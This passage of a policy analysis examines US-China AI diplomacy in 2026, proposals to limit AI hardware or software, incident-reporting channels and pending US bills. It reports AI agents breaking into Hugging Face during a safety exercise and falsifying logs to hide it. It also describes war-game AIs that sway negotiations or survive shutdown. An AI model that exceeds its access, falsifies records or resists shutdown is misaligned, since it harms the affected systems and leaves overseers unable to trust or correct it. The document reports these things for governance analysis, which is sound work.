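Destroying data centers would not be enough either, because the cheater's factories and robots could quickly build new ones. Both countries would have to leave their factories and robots open to attack as well, and enforcing the deal would then destroy most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully for the removal of export controls on its chips. Companies would fight much harder against the destruction of most of the economy.

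Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that the threat might fail. In his example, researchers make real progress on alignment, a new American president favors AI, and US companies announce that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but are not frightened enough to ruin their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than a race today, because the world would have had years to study the risks, and governments that expected a disaster would have acted.

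This reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and MACD cannot correct a mistake that every government makes. MACD should work best when a country is obviously cheating and others expect it to conquer them. It is much weaker against gradual violations that a country can plausibly claim are safe.

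Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems destroy the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would be disastrous. A system with a 1% chance of acting by mistake each year would have almost a 10% chance of doing so within a decade.

### Limiting hardware first

Forethought instead favors banning new data centers and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, countries would still have to build the extra compute before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative and said he would be happy with it.

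He still prefers to limit software, because nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also suspects that misalignment is more likely to come from new kinds of AI than from larger versions of familiar ones. With extra compute, developers could use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text. If such a design needed ten times as much compute, a country whose supply was growing tenfold every year or two could soon run it. A country with a fixed supply would have to accept much slower progress or use a design that people understood less well.

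Better software would also help hidden projects. To limit this, Forethought proposes tighter security. Like Plan A, it proposes algorithms that run well only in large or specialized data centers.

Its main argument for starting with software is that governments could change course later. If the new models proved hard to align, governments could allow more data centers. If they started with hardware and then found that MACD did not work, they would have to persuade people to destroy very expensive chips. But a dangerous algorithm can't be taken back either once enough people know it. Starting with software is therefore safer only if inspectors have already found nearly all the chips, leaving a hidden project too few to do much with a better algorithm.

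A hardware freeze would also preserve the tenfold lead in compute that *AI 2040* assumes the United States has over China before the deal. Forethought would welcome a plan that kept more of the present balance, because under Plan A China nearly catches up and could win if the deal collapsed. For the same reason, the United States would probably find a freeze easier to accept, but China would have much less to gain from signing.

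## Whether Washington and Beijing are racing, and what they have agreed

The scenarios assume that both governments want superintelligence and that it would be too dangerous for either to let the other have it first. In late 2026 American officials often talk this way, while Chinese officials talk more about using AI throughout the economy and keeping it under human control. The two governments began a dialogue on AI risks in September, but neither has agreed to slow down.

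### What Washington wants

President Trump told reporters on November 20, 2026, that "whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, said the same day that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead. Weeks before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

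The Trump administration now calls all AI, including ordinary chatbots, "super intelligence", or SI. Forecasters reserve the word for something far beyond today's AI, so American statements are easy to misread. When Trump says the United States must win at SI, he may only mean that it should have the best AI industry.

Bessent told CNBC that attackers use Chinese models for cyberattacks, and that the best defense is for American labs to stay at the frontier. His reason for staying ahead has little to do with a final victory. It would apply indefinitely, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

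Trump also hasn't prepared to give one company its rivals' compute, as the president does in *AI 2027*. He has left the companies to compete, tightened the rules on renting chips to China, and said he would stop American companies from building data centers abroad. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The American government wants to win, but so far it relies mostly on private companies.

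### What Beijing wants

China's main plan for AI focuses on adoption and does not include superintelligence among its targets. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Beijing's chip policy also suggests patience. Beijing has kept most of Nvidia's H200s out of the country so that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within two years would want every good chip it could get. Giving up compute now to build a domestic industry makes sense if the competition will last ten years or more.

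There is also no public sign that Beijing has merged the country's AI research or pooled its compute, which *AI 2027* predicted it would start doing in mid-2026.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal. China's government also set a goal, in a 2017 national plan, of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The government could change course without announcing it, and the H200 episode shows how quickly Chinese companies follow its guidance about chips. *AI 2027* may therefore have been wrong only about the timing of China's commitment.

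In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

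The essay is good evidence that people close to China's leaders know the argument that AI could escape control, but weaker evidence of what the leaders will do. Kokotajlo has said that they probably do not take loss of control very seriously, and the essay is a reason to doubt him. But a leader who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to want a joint limit and also reason to want China to get to the explosion first. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader both steals an American model and asks for a treaty.

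Overall, the evidence fits a Chinese government that wants to be a leading AI power and stop depending on American chips, but not one that has staked its future on reaching superintelligence before the United States.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think that describing AI as a race between the two countries adds to the danger. If American officials say the winner takes everything, Chinese officials have to consider the possibility that the United States means to dominate them, and they may speed up in response. American officials can then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right about the race.

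Game theory gives this argument some support, since two countries that would both prefer to stop can keep racing if each overestimates the other's determination. Something similar happened in the late 1950s. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, but American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor, and the warnings helped to justify a large buildup.

An editorial in the state-run *China Daily*, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), makes a political version of the argument. It argues that cooperation should come first, that competition should have limits, and that Washington should not turn technology into a contest between blocs. It also accuses the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. China has an interest in making this case because it wants the restrictions lifted.

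The usual reply is that the race exists regardless of what anyone calls it. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, whatever the government in Beijing intends. If American companies stopped, Moonshot and Zhipu would probably catch up just to win customers. A Chinese company could also build a misaligned superintelligence without an order from the state. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by the US broadcaster VOA, adds that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

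This reply is convincing about companies, which compete hard in both countries, but it is much weaker evidence that the two states are in an all-out race. The difference matters for policy because American opponents of regulation often argue that any delay would hand superintelligence to Beijing. A few competing Chinese companies with a small share of the world's compute are a less urgent threat than the single national project in *AI 2027*. The United States therefore probably has more room to regulate its companies than its officials suggest, at least while China's efforts remain divided.

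### From Beijing to Washington

The current talks date from Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterward, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. But as The Next Web pointed out at the time, they had not publicly agreed on what the "guardrails" they mentioned would cover, and they produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

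The AI dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round there. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security.

Xi then visited Washington. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said afterward that they had spent relatively little time on AI, mostly talking about his new name for it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. He also ruled out sharing American advances, saying that a country that is far ahead has no reason to share.

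The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on September 25. The two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, except that it wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI".

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

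### What an incident channel could do

Recent accidents show why the two governments might need such a channel. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

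If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whose article is quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack. A quick, detailed warning could help, especially if the agents' developer handed over records the other side could check.

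Experts disagree about when the governments would use the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments might never have discussed the break-in at Hugging Face under Chan's threshold, while Triolo's could have them in contact every week as agents become more common.

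Triolo also points out that a government can share only the information it has, so both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then employ technical staff to judge the reports.

Chinese commentators have proposed firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two countries should agree on which AI behavior counts as a severe loss of control, how soon it must be reported, what information to share and what happens to a country that fails to report. According to the post, negotiators had little time in September and planned to take up specific issues in November.

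Even a well-designed channel would do little about the central danger in the scenarios. Such a channel works only after something has visibly gone wrong, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri thinks the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful model. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 causes no accident that anyone could report, and the warning signs appear inside OpenBrain long before any release.

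### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Bessent said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries and did not propose any limit on development.

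Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. He said that people should take part in every military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

The first statement covers every military decision an AI makes, including a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only major actions. Bessent then gave a third version, in which no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve the whole operation at once. If one approval is enough, a general could launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets, and the United States would still be keeping the agreement.

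China's account was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. VOA found that the understanding Bessent described was not in any written statement released after the talks.

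In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent by agreeing that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional operations, but it is less clear. A decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and easy to identify, while armed forces use AI every day to sort images and pick out possible targets. Both countries also want to use more AI. In September, the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries.

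On November 20, Trump separately announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought minimal safeguards would be a good thing. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when asked what the safeguards would be, he said the two had not gone into definitions. At the Shenzhen summit, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

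### What the governments wrote down

| Outcome | Form | What the governments left open |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September) | Separate written statements by the White House and China's foreign ministry | Any goal beyond exchanging views |
| A communication channel for AI incidents (September) | The same two statements | What counts as an incident, who uses the channel and what they have to disclose |
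| Preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control (November) | China's written account of the meeting | What control requires |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November) | Bessent's television interview | Which actions are major, how much involvement is enough and how anyone would check |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks to reporters | What they are and when they would apply |

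None of these is a treaty, and none limits how either country trains AI or how much compute it uses. On the day they met, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin did adopt a written declaration on other matters. According to Realitatea, its four points cover strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

An oral understanding may still prevent some accidents if both presidents tell their generals to keep people in charge. But officials can deny or reinterpret an unwritten agreement, and a later president may not feel bound by it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Even Plan A's first, rushed agreement would demand far more, since each country would have to declare its chips and stop training new models.

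### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the exchange promised for November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as November 27 and said both sides had confirmed it. Abiri's November 24 column still described the exchange as planned for that month, so the Shenzhen meeting was apparently not meant to replace it. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the exchange happened or what came of it.

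The timing was poor because on November 25, two days before the reported date, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China said it reserved the right to respond. The countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its ban on selling several minerals to the United States only until January 27.

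The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and the same two officials, Bessent and He, lead both. They already know each other and have direct access to their presidents, which probably helped the dialogue start quickly. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Reasons to want a slowdown

Washington's best reason to want a slowdown is that an intelligence explosion that goes wrong in 2027 or 2028 would most likely start in an American data center. A verified deal would let the United States slow its AI companies without losing its lead to China. The administration is also under pressure at home. A series of technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director in November, and voters in both parties turned against the unchecked growth of data centers.

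The Trump administration sees the US lead in AI as its main protection, and a slowdown would put that lead at risk. Chan writes in The Straits Times that Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident the United States is ahead, but Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

China seems to have more to gain from a common limit. It is behind and has far less compute, and a limit would stop the United States from turning a small lead into a decisive one. If Beijing cares mainly about adoption, it would also give up little by accepting a limit on frontier models, because Chinese companies could keep putting existing AI into factories and hospitals. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that fear of losing control could be another motive for agreeing.

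The drawback for China would be verification. Inspectors would have to visit its data centers and find its smuggled chips, and Beijing would have to trust that Washington was not looking for a new way to hold it back. The *China Daily* editorial shows how easily Chinese officials could suspect this while export controls remain. A government that expects to make its own advanced chips in the 2030s may also prefer to wait until it can negotiate from a stronger position.

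So far, neither side has a strong enough reason to make the first serious offer. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Melanie Sisson of Brookings is more hopeful and thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

### War games and the odds of a deal

The AI Futures Project has run roughly 100 tabletop exercises, or war games. Players fairly often make deals to shut down AI development, but usually too late. By the time they are frightened enough to agree, a misaligned AI may already be able to influence the negotiations or survive the shutdown.

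In these games, people who take the danger seriously often look for a deal, even when they are playing rivals. As forecasts, the games could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about a deal. Players spend a few hours on a story about dangerous AI, so they may take the danger more seriously than a real president would. They also don't have to win over a parliament, an army or an industry worth trillions of dollars. But the group's standard exercise starts only months before superintelligence, so any deal is more likely to come late. Governments that began preparing years earlier might do better.

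*AI 2040* judges that something like Plan A has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If Kokotajlo is right that Plan A would carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, the chance of getting such a deal and avoiding catastrophe under it is about 4% to 17%. So even Plan A's supporters have to expect that the outcome will probably depend on something else, such as what the United States does alone.

Diplomacy in 2026 moved too slowly to justify much higher odds. The two governments agreed on a dialogue in May but did not hold its first round until September, and by November they still had not publicly defined an incident. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, negotiators working at this speed might have a reporting system by then but almost certainly not an inspection system. A serious accident could speed up the negotiations, as it often does in the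 games.

### American bills that could limit the pace

Congress could give the US government clearer powers to slow AI without waiting for China. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

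The SAFE AI Act has the strongest controls on speed, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would do less to address an intelligence explosion, since a company could keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

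The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if that happened on the first day of 2027. Some members of Congress want much faster action. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that Congress could not wait until 2027.

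Such a law could also help the United States negotiate with China. The evaluators would learn what each company was training, which American officials would need to know before they could make Beijing any promises about that training. China would have more reason to believe an American offer to slow down if the US government already had the legal power to enforce a slowdown and had used that power at least once.
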